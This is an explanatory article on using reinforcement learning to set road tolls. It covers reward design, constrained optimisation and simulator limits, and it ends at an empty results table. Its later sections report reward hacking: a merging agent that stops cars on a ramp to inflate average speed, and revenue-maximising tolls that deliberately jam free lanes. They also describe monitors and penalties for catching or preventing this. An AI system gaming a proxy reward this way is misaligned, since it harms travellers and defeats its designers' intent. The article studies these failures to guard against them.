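# Using reinforcement learning to set road prices: reward design, safety constraints and the risk of unintended traffic effects

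## Road prices and learning agents: the background

Congestion pricing means charging drivers for using a road when their presence slows other people down. The idea goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, but London began charging only in 2003, Stockholm in 2007 and New York in January 2025. Elsewhere in the United States, the usual form is the express lane, which runs beside free "general-purpose" lanes and often has a toll that changes with traffic. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error to choose actions that raise a numerical score over time. Researchers have used it to train agents to set tolls in simulated traffic.

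### Why charge for a road

The textbook case has two roads between the same two places, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through it in full. The first road always takes one hour. The second takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it, so it takes six minutes if a tenth of them use it and an hour if all of them do.

Without a toll everyone takes the second road, because it is never slower than the first and is faster whenever anyone stays off it. So x = 1 and every driver spends an hour. No driver can do better by switching, and yet a better arrangement exists. The average travel time is

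x · x + (1 − x) · 1

and its slope, 2x − 1, is zero at x = 1/2. With half the drivers on each road, one half spend an hour, the other half spend thirty minutes, and the average is 0.75 hours. Game theorists call the ratio between the selfish outcome and the best one, here 4/3, the price of anarchy.

A driver joining the second road counts the x hours of the trip but ignores the delay to everyone already there, which is called the congestion externality. Travel time rises one for one with the share of drivers on the road, and a share x of drivers experiences the increase, so the delay imposed on others is also x. If the authority charges a toll worth x hours, a driver compares 2x hours on the second road with 1 hour on the other, and the two are equally attractive when x = 1/2. Converting this toll to money requires a value of time, the amount a driver will pay to save an hour. At $20 an hour,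 the toll at the best split is $10.

By the same reasoning, the toll on any road whose travel time depends only on its own traffic should equal the flow multiplied by the slope of travel time with respect to flow, both taken at the best pattern of traffic. Economists call this marginal-cost pricing. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) writes the rule as τ = f · ℓ′(f), where τ is the toll, f the flow and ℓ the travel time, assuming that the total number of trips is fixed.

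If all drivers value time equally, the toll makes none of them better off. Those on the second road now travel for half an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour of their time, while those on the first road still travel for an hour. The toll receipts equal the full value of the time saved, an average of a quarter of an hour per driver, so whether drivers benefit depends on how the authority uses the money.

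The rule also needs information that road authorities rarely have. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) takes the same two roads and lets the total demand be μ instead of 1. The marginal-cost toll is then the smaller of μ and 1/2. Suppose the authority expects a demand of 1/4 and sets the toll at 1/4, but the full demand of 1 turns up. Drivers fill the second road until x + 1/4 = 1, so three quarters of them use it, and the average travel time is about 0.81 hours instead of 0.75. A flat toll of 1/2 would be right at every level of demand in this tiny network, but in a real network such a toll can't be read off a diagram. Sharon (2021), in *Alleviating Road Traffic Congestion with Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the calculation relies on a known relation between flow and travel time, which is not available for real traffic. A learning agent could help here because it needs no formula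 for the slope and can instead try tolls and record what follows.

Jalota, Di and Elmachtoub (2026), in *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing*, compared flat tolls with ideal time-varying ones in two classic models, fitted to the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge and to New York. The best flat toll for revenue brought in roughly 80 to 90% of what the ideal varying toll would, and total costs to travellers were at most 8 to 25% above the minimum. Under conditions matching the tolls now in force in those two places, the cost gap was below 1%. The gap widens where public transport is a poor substitute for driving. These results come from stylised models, but they suggest that beating a road with no toll is a weak test for an agent, because a well-chosen flat toll is much harder to beat.

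### One gantry through the loop

The example below simplifies the set-up in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Pricing of Express Lanes* (Pandey, Wang and Boyles, 2019) to a single gantry, with invented numbers. The gantry is at the entrance to an express lane, and its toll changes every five minutes. The example begins at 7:30 in the morning.

The true state of the road is the position of every vehicle, where each driver is going, and what each would pay to save time. The simulator represents this state as a list of the number of vehicles of each type in each short stretch of road, plus the time of day. The time matters because the same queue needs a different toll at the start of the rush hour than at the end.

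A pricing agent observes only part of the state of the road. Loop detectors in the road surface count passing vehicles, and subtracting the count leaving a stretch from the count entering it gives an estimate of the number on it. The estimate has some error, so a stretch with 400 vehicles might give a reading of 390. The detectors also don't measure what drivers are willing to pay, so a queue of drivers who would pay $10 gives the same reading as an equally long queue of drivers who would turn away at $3. The RL literature calls this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process.

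The agent's action is the toll, which it chooses from the readings using a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions. Here the policy is a neural network that outputs an average toll, say $4.00. The program then draws the toll for the next five minutes at random from a bell curve around that average. The randomness is for training, since an agent that always charged $4.00 would never learn what happens at $4.60.

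The agent receives its reward five minutes later. Pandey and colleagues tried two rewards. The first is revenue, which is the toll multiplied by the number of vehicles that entered the express lane. The second is the negative of total travel time. If 600 vehicles were on the corridor for those five minutes, they spent 50 vehicle-hours there, and the reward is −50. The choice matters because the agent will maximise the number it is given, whatever the designers meant by it. Revenue-maximising tolls, for instance, can let the free lanes jam first so that drivers pay more for the express lane later.

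Meanwhile, drivers have chosen their lanes and traffic has moved on, which gives the next state. The detectors report again at 7:35, the policy sets a new toll, and the loop repeats until rush hour ends. Each run is called an episode, and the agent is trained to maximize the total reward over the episode. A toll that looks good at 7:35 can be bad if it causes a queue at 8:15. Working out which of the morning's tolls caused that queue is called the credit assignment problem.

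### How the policy improves

Pandey and colleagues use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. The recipe is to run the policy, check which of its random choices turned out better than expected, and shift the network's internal weights so that those choices become more likely and the disappointing ones less so. In symbols, the direction of the shift is the average over episodes of

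Σ ∇ log π(a | o) · A

where the sum runs over the steps of the episode, π(a | o) is the probability of charging toll a after observation o, and A, the advantage, is how much better things went from that point on than the agent had reason to expect. A second neural network supplies the expectation. Only rewards that come after a toll count towards its score, since a price charged at 8:00 cannot have caused a queue at 7:30.

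In a small example, the average toll is $4.00 and the standard deviation of the bell curve is $0.60. In one episode the draw is $4.60, and the rest of the morning uses 480 vehicle-hours where the second network had predicted 500, so the advantage is +20. In another the draw is $3.40 and the rest of the morning uses 515, so the advantage is −15. For a bell curve, the push on the average is the draw minus the average, divided by the squared standard deviation, times the advantage. The push is about +33 in the first episode and +25 in the second. Both raise the average toll, the first because a high toll used fewer vehicle-hours than predicted and the second because a low toll used more. With a step size of 0.001, the average moves from $4.00 to about $4.03.

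Two episodes are far too few to tell whether a toll worked, because a morning can go well simply because demand was light. Only averaging over many runs separates the effect of the toll from that of demand. A large update based on noisy evidence can ruin a working policy, so proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the two algorithms that Pandey and colleagues tested, removes any incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in a single update.

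Researchers train agents in simulation because trial and error on a real road would expose actual drivers to every bad toll in the training run. Sharon lists this kind of exploration among the main obstacles to using RL in live traffic.

### Keeping an agent within limits

Designers usually want certain limits to hold regardless of the reward, such as a maximum toll or a minimum speed in the express lane. They have three main tools for this.

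Clipping is the simplest safety constraint. If the network's output is $11.20 and the ceiling is $10, the gantry charges $10. Pandey and colleagues bound their tolls this way. Clipping guarantees that the toll stays between the floor and the ceiling, but traffic in an express lane can still come to a standstill at any toll in that range.

A designer can influence traffic as well as prices by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an outcome is bad, for example a fixed amount for every minute in which the express lane runs below 45 miles an hour. But if letting traffic fall below that speed adds more to the reward than the penalty subtracts, training will favour letting it happen.

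Constrained optimisation starts from the limit itself. The designer defines a cost, such as the number of slow minutes, picks the largest acceptable value d, and asks for the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where J is the expected total reward and C the expected total cost. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the standard method. The agent trains on the reward minus λ times the cost, as with a penalty, but the weight λ, known as the multiplier, is not fixed. After each round of training the program updates it:

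λ ← max(0, λ + α · (C(π) − d))

with α a small step size. While the policy breaks the limit, λ rises. When the policy has slack, λ falls, though never below zero.

Suppose the reward is revenue per morning, the limit is 10 slow minutes, and only three policies are available. The last three columns of the table give revenue minus the weighted cost for three values of λ, which is measured in dollars per slow minute.

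| Policy | Revenue | Slow minutes | Score at λ = 10 | Score at λ = 24 | Score at λ = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5,000 | 30 | 4,700 | 4,280 | 1,400 |
| B | $4,600 | 10 | 4,500 | 4,360 | 3,400 |
| C | $3,800 | 2 | 3,780 | 3,752 | 3,560 |

Policy B is the right choice because it earns the most among the policies that respect the limit. Guessing a fixed penalty of $10 leads to A, which has three times the permitted number of slow minutes, while guessing $120 leads to C, which earns $800 a morning less than B even though B already meets the limit. The multiplier method finds B without a guess. It starts at λ = 0 with α = 0.6. The agent chooses A, which exceeds the limit by 20 minutes, so λ rises by 12. The agent still chooses A at λ = 12, so λ rises to 24. The agent then chooses B, which meets the limit exactly, and λ stops changing. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the multiplier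 as the "price" of violating the constraint, and it affects the agent roughly as a congestion toll affects drivers.

The limit applies to the expected number of slow minutes, so it can hold on average while some mornings exceed it. If policy B did not exist, an agent could meet the limit by running A on two mornings in every seven and C on the other five. The average would be exactly 10 slow minutes, but drivers on those two mornings would still get 30. A rule that must hold at every moment is stricter, and Kushwaha and colleagues note that engineers commonly enforce it from outside the learning process, with a filter that overrides unsafe actions. The most basic such filter clips the toll. The agent can also break the limit during training, while λ is still rising, and λ can overshoot and oscillate. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes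 using techniques from control engineering to damp these oscillations.

Pandey and colleagues let the agent violate the minimum speed requirement for the express lane and measured how often it did so, as the share of road stretches and time steps with too many vehicles. They reasoned that an unbreakable rule would have been useless in training because random surges in demand create bottlenecks at merges that no toll can prevent.

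### What the simulators leave out

An agent trained in simulation learns how the simulator behaves. The two parts of the simulator that matter here are the one that moves vehicles and the one that models drivers' choices.

Queue models are the simplest way to simulate traffic. They represent a road as a free-flowing stretch that ends in a bottleneck, which lets a fixed number of vehicles through per minute. In the most basic version, the point queue, waiting vehicles take up no space. *Nash Flows over Time with Spillback* (2018) treats this as a serious defect, because a real queue grows back through the previous junction and blocks drivers who weren't going to use the bottleneck, an effect traffic engineers call spillback. Capping the number of vehicles a road can hold fixes this, and Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan call the result a spatial queue in *Transportation Network Analysis* (2025).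 Even then, the model frees up room at the back of the queue the instant a car leaves the front, whereas in real traffic the gap has to travel backwards, car by car. Jalota and colleagues also note that the standard bottleneck model keeps a road's capacity constant, although a real road lets fewer vehicles through beyond a certain density.

Flow models, also called macroscopic models, treat traffic much like a fluid and calculate density, speed and flow for each section of road. Pandey and colleagues used one of these, the cell transmission model, which runs fast and plausibly reproduces how queues grow and shrink. It doesn't represent individual vehicles, so a section may contain 7.3 cars, and it leaves out manoeuvres such as braking sharply or cutting into a gap.

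Microscopic models move each vehicle separately, at time steps of a second or less, using rules for following the car in front and changing lanes. *Categories of Traffic Analysis Tools*, a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), warns that the computing load usually limits both the size of the network and the number of runs, which is a problem for reinforcement learning because it needs so many episodes. The driving rules also need calibrating. Mesoscopic models fall between microscopic models and flow models. They follow individual vehicles but, in the definition used by the National Academies' *Practices for Operational Traffic Simulation Models* (2025), move them link by link instead of along detailed trajectories.

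Such compromises can introduce errors that go unnoticed. *Revisiting mesoscopic traffic flow simulation in SUMO* (Ni, Akopian and colleagues, 2026) compared the mesoscopic and microscopic modes of SUMO, a widely used open-source simulator, over three hours of traffic on a corridor of six short one-lane links with traffic signals. Upstream of the bottleneck, the mesoscopic mode produced jams that started later, cleared sooner and were less dense, because of how it handled the gaps that travel backwards through a queue. The paper did not study tolls, but its results suggest that an agent trained on jams that are too mild is unlikely to learn the prices that would prevent worse ones. The paper's replacement model matched the microscopic results, and the SUMO team was adding a version of it to the software at the time of publication.

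The second part, the driver-choice model, is harder to check. Pandey and colleagues assumed that drivers choose lanes using only the current toll and travel time, with no memory of earlier trips. In their model, the toll also doesn't affect how many people set out. The travel demand models that planners use cover whether, when and how people travel, but FHWA says they represent the dynamics of traffic poorly. Li, Bai and colleagues (2022) add in *A Bibliometric Analysis and Review on Reinforcement Learning for Transportation Applications* that accidents and disruptions are difficult to simulate, and that the size of the resulting gap between synthetic data and real roads is unknown.

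### Spillover and equity

Almost every real scheme charges for only some roads at some hours. A spillover is a change in traffic on roads or at times the scheme does not charge for, compared with what traffic would have been without the scheme. Spillover is different from spillback. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* that a toll may slow free roads by pushing traffic onto them, or may speed them up by reducing the total number of vehicles. They found the second effect in New York.

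A toll's effect on a city's traffic depends on what the drivers it deters do instead. Suppose the counters on a toll road record 100 fewer cars an hour. Seventy of those drivers use a parallel street, ten travel after charging ends, and twenty take the train or stay at home. The city has lost only 20 car trips, the parallel street has gained 70 cars, and whether total travel time fell depends on how congested that street already was. The two-road example leaves out this congestion, because its first road takes an hour however many drivers the toll diverts onto it. A simulator with a fixed number of trips can show diversion but not the removal of trips. There are hints in field data that tolls do both. In a consultancy's collection of 76 toll facilities, which the Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation (CIHT) describes in *Study finds road tolls lower traffic levels by 25%*,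 the median fall in traffic was 25%, but only about 15% where drivers had no alternative route.

Equity concerns how a scheme distributes its charges and time savings among groups of travellers, for instance by income or home area. A reward based on total travel time does not measure it. If half the drivers in the two-road example value an hour at $40 and the other half at $10, a $10 toll on the second road separates the two groups. The $40 group pays the toll to use the faster road, saves half an hour worth $20, and comes out $10 ahead. The $10 group moves to the slow road and still travels for one hour, as it did before the toll. Average travel time is 0.75 hours, as in the original example, so the agent's reward would be the same, even though all of the gain to drivers has gone to those who value their time more, who tend to be wealthier.

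Researchers measure equity in different ways, which can give conflicting results. One approach compares income groups. In the congestion charge simulated in *Fuel tax loss in a world of electric mobility* (2024), the highest earners paid the most in euros, about €4.30 a day, but middle-to-low earners lost the most after adjusting for what a euro is worth to each group. Another uses the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gains the same amount and close to 1 when one person gains everything. *Dynamic multi-agent deep reinforcement learning-based pricing and incentivization approach* (2026) reports the index both within classes of traveller and across all of them. In the scenario with the lowest overall index, 0.57, gains within one class were slightly less equal than in another scenario. A Gini index of gains also does not account for who was poor to begin with, so a scheme can score well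 even if its charges fall mainly on people who can least afford them.

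## Average speed as a reward: the on-ramp merging experiment

A reward can look sensible and still lead an agent to make traffic worse. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how this happens by training agents on rewards they had deliberately made slightly wrong. In one experiment, the agent drives cars that have to merge onto a highway. The experiment has no toll, but its training loop is the same as for the toll gantry, including the use of PPO, and a road authority could easily make the same mistake in its reward.

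### A car that stops on the ramp

The experiment uses Flow, a research simulator that extends SUMO. Most cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving in which each driver goes as fast as possible but brakes when too close to the car ahead. Cars from an on-ramp have to join a straight stretch of highway, and the agent controls some of them. For each of its cars, the agent receives the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind, then chooses an acceleration.

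Pan and colleagues wanted short commutes and smooth driving. They called the score for this goal the true reward and used it only to grade the finished policies. They trained the agent on a proxy reward, which replaced commute time with the average speed of all vehicles. The two measures seem interchangeable, since faster traffic normally means shorter trips.

Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little, but agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there. The highway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to brake for merging cars, so average speed rose. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found the same behaviour when they trained their own agents in this environment. The stopped cars blocked those behind them, and average commute time rose for as long as the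 simulation ran.

An invented example shows how average speed and commute time can both go up. Ten cars each have three miles to travel. Eight are on the highway and two are on the ramp, with the agent's car in front. The agent's score is the average speed over the first three minutes.

| | Agent's car merges | Agent's car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 8 highway cars | 45 mph | 60 mph |
| Speed of the 2 ramp cars | 45 mph | 0 mph |
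| Average speed | 45 mph | 48 mph |
| Average trip time | 4 minutes | 9 minutes, if police clear the ramp after half an hour |

A stopped car can lower the average speed only by its own share, because speed can't fall below zero. But the time it loses keeps growing while it waits, so the average trip time has no upper limit if nobody clears the ramp. At these speeds, stopping raises the score only if more than three quarters of the cars are on the highway. With six on the highway and four on the ramp, stopping would give an average of 36 mph, and the agent would score higher by merging.

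### Three ways to get a reward wrong

Pan and colleagues sort reward errors into three kinds, and each has a counterpart in toll setting.

Misweighting means that the reward measures the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. The paper's example is a reward that combines commute time with a penalty on acceleration, meant to reduce carbon emissions. If the penalty is too small, the agent will cause more emissions than the designers would accept for the time saved. The $10 penalty per slow minute in the earlier table of toll policies was also misweighted, because it was too small to enforce the limit.

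In an ontological error, the reward uses the wrong measure for the right concept, such as average speed for short commutes. A toll agency would make a similar error if it used revenue to measure congestion relief. Drivers pay more when the express lane saves them more time, but it also saves them more time when the free lanes are jammed, so a jam-and-harvest policy raises revenue by making congestion in the free lanes worse.

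A reward has a scope error when it covers too small an area or too short a period. Pan and colleagues imagine a city that monitors speeds only on its highways, because monitoring every road would cost too much, and so pushes congestion onto local streets. A toll agent could do the same if its reward counted delay only on the tolled road. In the earlier spillover example, the agent would get credit for all 100 cars that left the toll road and no penalty for the 70 that moved to a parallel street. A reward that counts delay only until charging ends would also miss any queue that forms afterwards.

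Laidlaw and colleagues point out that hard constraints shift the difficulty from choosing the right reward to choosing the right constraints. For example, a minimum speed on the highway would not stop an agent from blocking the ramp.

### Larger networks and sudden shifts

Pan and colleagues tested four faulty rewards in traffic, some on the merging road and some on a highway that narrows from four lanes to two and then one. For each reward, they trained policy networks of many sizes. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest across all their environments, which also included pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. The table shows whether the true reward fell, and whether it fell abruptly at some network size.

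| Fault in the traffic reward | Kind of error | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Penalty on lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |

The first row shows that a faulty reward is not always harmful. Across all the environments, five of the nine faulty rewards led to a lower true reward. Traffic accounted for three of the four sudden shifts, which Pan and colleagues call phase transitions. Once the policy network exceeds a critical size, the policy switches from merging to blocking the ramp, so results from smaller networks were little help in predicting the change.

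Pan and colleagues also varied another measure of capability, how precisely a traffic agent could control its cars. They kept the neural network's size fixed and rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a set step. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. This suggests that a toll authority should repeat its tests after a change that looks purely technical, such as a larger neural network or a move from 50-cent to 5-cent toll steps.

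Pan and colleagues tested whether a monitor could catch the bad policies by measuring how far each policy's actions differed from those of a small policy known to be acceptable, which had a single layer of four units. One of the authors had labelled 23 policies trained on average speed, seven of them as problematic. Two detectors that averaged the differences over a run ranked a random bad policy above a random good one only 53% and 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A third, based on the range of the differences, reached 71%. When the reward measured speed only near the merge, the averaging detectors reached 75% and the third only 57%. An authority that didn't already know how its reward was flawed would not know which detector to use.

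A positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward does not rule out exploitation either. Pan and colleagues found a clear positive correlation in most of their cases, even in policies that exploited the proxy. Average speed in the merging experiment was an exception, with a negative correlation.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues found that higher speeds correlated with shorter commutes in the merging environment when the driving was human-like. The correlation breaks down only when an agent does things that human drivers hardly ever do, such as stopping on a ramp indefinitely.

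They built their definition of reward hacking on this observation. It starts from a base policy, an existing way of acting that the designers trust. A reward is a reasonable proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy achieves a lower true reward than the base policy. The correlation requirement rules out rewards that never made sense, such as one for long commutes. The base policy sets the threshold because designers whose agent does worse might as well have kept it. For a toll agent, the natural base policy would be the toll schedule already in force.

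The remedy is to penalise the agent for straying from the base policy. Training maximises

J(π) − λ · √χ²

where J is the expected proxy reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how differently the two policies spend their time. To compute χ², take each combination of situation and action, square the share of time the new policy spends in it, divide by the base policy's share, add up the results and subtract 1.

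Suppose there are only two situations, stopped on the ramp and everything else, and the base policy spends 0.1% of its time stopped. A new policy that spends 0.2% of its time stopped has a √χ² of about 0.03. One that spends 20% has a √χ² of about 6.3, so its penalty is roughly 200 times as large. The real simulation has too many situations to count, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and use its output to estimate the ratio of their time shares in each situation.

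They also prove that a policy must earn more true reward than the base policy whenever its gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations, exceeds √(1 − r²) · √χ². If r is 0.6, the factor √(1 − r²) is 0.8, and the policy that spends 20% of its time stopped would need a gain of more than five standard deviations. The result applies only to policies that stay within situations the base policy also reaches, and there may be no policy that meets the condition.

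The base policy in the merging experiment was a network trained to imitate the Intelligent Driver Model. The table shows the median true reward, in thousands, over five training runs. Values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy reward alone | −57.38 |
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Proxy reward, χ² penalty on actions only | −1.29 |
| Proxy reward, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 |
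| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, the agent did about 25 times worse than the base policy. With the best penalty, it closed more than four fifths of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. Penalising only unusual actions, which resembles common practice in training chatbots, worked almost as well here but much worse in the insulin experiment. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training settings so that agents without a penalty would hack the reward, so the result without a penalty isn't evidence of how often reward hacking would happen by accident.

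Setting the penalty too weak was much worse than setting it too strong. The best result came at λ = 0.00004. At a quarter of that strength, the true reward fell to −54.35, nearly as bad as with no penalty. At five times that strength, it was −1.85, still better than the base policy.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) objects that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best setting using the true reward, which a designer would not have. The objection is fair for the −1.15 result, but it doesn't rule out the method in this environment. The theory sets λ at √(1 − r²) times the proxy reward's standard deviation of 0.0002, so λ never needs to exceed 0.0002. A designer who didn't know r could have used that maximum and got −1.85.

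Liu and colleagues also found that policies trained this way still entered some situations that the base policy never reached, because the second network had too little training. More training reduced these visits. Their own method assumes that the true reward could be any function with the given correlation to the proxy, and trains the agent against the worst of these functions. In the merging environment and others, its worst-case results were better than those of Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and its true reward was comparable. Some advantage in the worst case is expected, because their method optimises for it.

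### Repairing the reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that if the trusted policy is poor, an agent kept close to it will also perform poorly, while loosening the penalty for departing from it lets the agent exploit the reward again. A city that used a badly designed toll schedule as its trusted policy would face this choice, and would have to fix the reward itself to avoid it.

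Designers can do this by hand, but only for failures they have thought of. The merging reward in *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) counts average speed on the highway and on the merging lane separately, and penalizes time spent below a minimum speed. In the ten-car example, adding the two lanes' average speeds would give 90 for merging and 60 for stopping. *Z-Merge* (2025) instead has separate penalties for cars stuck at the end of the acceleration lane and for queues.

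Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill automate the repair. Their program trains a policy on the current reward, then collects judgements comparing pairs of runs, one from this policy and one from a reference policy. It uses these judgements to learn a correction to the reward, mainly by lowering the score of behaviour in the rejected runs, and then trains again. In the merging environment, the policy trained on the repaired reward drove better than the reference policy, even when the reference was a randomly initialised network. The method's advantage over others that learn from such judgements was not statistically significant in this environment. The judgements came from a formula based on the true reward, so the experiment doesn't show how well the repair would work with real people.

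Another approach filters the experiences an agent learns from. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) describe an agent that forecasts, after each surprising experience, how it would behave with and without learning from it. The agent discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score under its current estimate of what is valuable. This method needs no trusted policy, but its initial data must contain no examples of the exploit. It performed about as well as training on the true reward in small grid worlds and simulated robots. Opryshko and colleagues did not test it on traffic.

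All of these methods except the hand-written rewards involve running a policy in a simulator or on the road before anyone can correct it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tried to get the reward right beforehand, on tasks that included controlling vehicles on a highway. Asking a language model to write the reward often failed, and even an extremely detailed description of the goal often produced a reward no better than one written with no description. They had more success when language models proposed a short list of measurable features and the program learned their weights from choices between imagined outcomes. For the ramp, such a choice might be between an average of 48 mph with two cars stuck and an average of 45 mph with none.

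## Express lanes in Texas: revenue as a reward

Average speed in the merging experiment was a stand-in for what the designers wanted, but some road operators want toll revenue itself. *Revenue Maximizing Dynamic Tolls for Managed Lanes* (Göçmen, Phillips and van Ryzin, 2015) describes partnerships in which a private company builds express lanes and keeps some or all of the tolls, as on the LBJ Freeway near Dallas. A reward based on revenue can therefore match the operator's goal exactly and still be wrong for the public.

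Pandey and colleagues trained some agents to maximise revenue and others to minimise travel time on the same simulated roads, so their results show how far the two goals conflict. The study has several versions with different results. The figures below come from the September 2019 version unless otherwise noted.

### Four simulated roads

Two of the four modeled roads are real express lanes in Texas. The model of the LBJ lanes in Dallas covers two hours of traffic on 2.91 miles with four toll points. The model of the MoPac lanes in Austin covers three hours of the evening peak on 11.1 miles northbound, with three entrances and two exits. The other two roads are invented, one with a single entrance to the express lane and one with two. Only MoPac has realistic demand, with 49,273 vehicles from a traffic model of the Austin area. The LBJ demand is artificial, so those results reflect the road's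 layout more than actual Dallas traffic.

The agent can charge between $0.10 and $4.00 at each toll point. It sets new tolls every five minutes, or every minute on the single-entrance road. It observes traffic only through vehicle counts from detectors. When Pandey and colleagues limited the agent to counts from a single stretch of LBJ, it learned to raise revenue about as fast as before. They suspect this is because congestion in one part of a corridor is closely related to congestion in the rest.

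For each toll interval, the revenue reward is

r = Σ β · y

where the sum runs over all toll points and all six-second steps of the simulation, β is the toll at a point, and y is the number of vehicles that pass it in one step. The travel-time reward is

r = −Σ n

where n is the number of vehicles anywhere on the corridor, in the express lane or the free lanes, at each step. Six hundred of these vehicle-steps make one vehicle-hour.

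The toll appears in the revenue formula but not in the travel-time formula. Revenue reflects a toll within minutes, but a toll may shorten a queue only much later, which makes credit assignment harder for an agent rewarded for short travel times. Pandey and colleagues found revenue easier to learn for this reason. On the two invented roads, travel time had still not settled after 200 rounds of training. An operator who tried both rewards might prefer revenue simply because its training curves look better.

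### Jam first, charge later

Maximising revenue can mean deliberately making traffic worse. Suppose every driver values time at $20 an hour, and so will pay up to $1 to save 3 minutes or $4 to save 12. The rush hour has two half-hour periods, and the express lane has room for 1,000 cars in each.

| | Steady toll | Jam-and-harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved by the express lane, first period | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
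| Toll, first period | $1 | $4 |
| Buyers, first period | 1,000 | 0 |
| Time saved by the express lane, second period | 3 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Toll, second period | $1 | $4 |
| Buyers, second period | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total revenue | $2,000 | $4,000 |

In the first period, nobody pays $4 to save three minutes, so the thousand cars that would have used the express lane at $1 join the free lanes. At 2,200 vehicles an hour per lane, the capacity in the Texas simulations, three free lanes need about nine minutes to clear the extra cars. The express lane therefore saves 12 minutes instead of 3 in the second period, and the operator can charge four times as much. The operator gains $2,000, but if another 3,000 drivers stay in the free lanes and lose nine extra minutes each, they lose 450 hours, worth $9,000.

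The agent can find this strategy because it maximises revenue over the whole episode, and Pandey and colleagues gave late revenue the same weight as early revenue. Giving up $1,000 in the first period to gain $3,000 in the second raises the agent's score. An agent that maximised revenue over only the next toll interval would charge $1.

Göçmen and colleagues, who did not use reinforcement learning, named the strategy "jam and harvest". They simulated ten miles of the SR 91 highway in Orange County, California, with five free lanes and two express lanes, and fitted the model to data on traffic and lane choice. They compared a timetable of hourly tolls, chosen in advance to maximize revenue over the day, with a myopic baseline that sets the toll to maximize revenue from the vehicles arriving next.

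Eastbound, the timetable charged about $3 in quiet hours. Its tolls rose steeply a few hours before the afternoon peak, in several cases to the study's $100 maximum, and nearly all arriving drivers took the free lanes. The timetable earned an average of $153,087 a day, 22% more than the myopic rule. Adjusting it to current delays raised the gain to 34%. Westbound, where the peak is less pronounced, the gains were about 3% without the adjustment and 9% with it.

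The strategy works only when there is enough traffic to fill the free lanes. In a simplified version with a three-hour peak, planning ahead raised revenue by about 1% when 8,000 vehicles an hour arrived at the peak, by 22% at 9,000 and by 38% at 10,000. Pan and colleagues found similar sudden shifts as neural networks got larger, but here higher demand causes the shift. An agent that behaves well in tests with moderate traffic could start jamming the free lanes when traffic grows by an eighth.

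Göçmen and colleagues assumed that tolls and queues don't change how many people drive or when. If some drivers left earlier to avoid both, the operator would have fewer drivers to charge. Göçmen and colleagues still expect the pattern to hold, because rush-hour jams persist on many roads that already have high peak tolls. Their simulation shows what a revenue-maximising operator could do on SR 91, but the actual operator's stated aim was to keep the express lanes flowing freely.

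### Measuring the jam

Pandey and colleagues defined two statistics for jam-and-harvest. The first, JAH₁, is the largest gap at any moment between the number of vehicles in the free lanes and the number in the express lanes:

JAH₁ = max over time of (N_free − N_express)

This number depends on how many lanes a road has, so the second statistic, JAH₂, first divides each count by the number of vehicles that would fit in those lanes at a standstill:

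JAH₂ = max over time of (N_free / K_free − N_express / K_express)

JAH₂ ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose a three-mile road has three free lanes and one express lane, and each mile of lane holds 265 stationary vehicles, as in the simulations. The free lanes can hold 2,385 vehicles and the express lane 795. If the gap is largest when the free lanes contain 1,200 vehicles and the express lane 80, JAH₁ is 1,120 and JAH₂ is 0.50 − 0.10, or 0.40.

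To check that the measure matches the behaviour, Pandey and colleagues tested random tolls on LBJ. In a run with a JAH₂ of 0.22, vehicles began using the express lane after 25 minutes. In a run with a JAH₂ of 0.49, they didn't enter it until about 38 minutes, when the free lanes were already heavily congested, and revenue was more than three times as high.

A high value doesn't prove the tolls caused the jam, though. On the single-entrance road, JAH₂ is 0.34 whether the agent maximises revenue or minimises travel time, because the free lanes jam in both cases. The statistics are more useful for comparing two policies on the same road.

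### What the extra revenue costs

The table shows the best policy for each reward on each road.

| Road | Reward | Revenue | Vehicle-hours | JAH₁ | JAH₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
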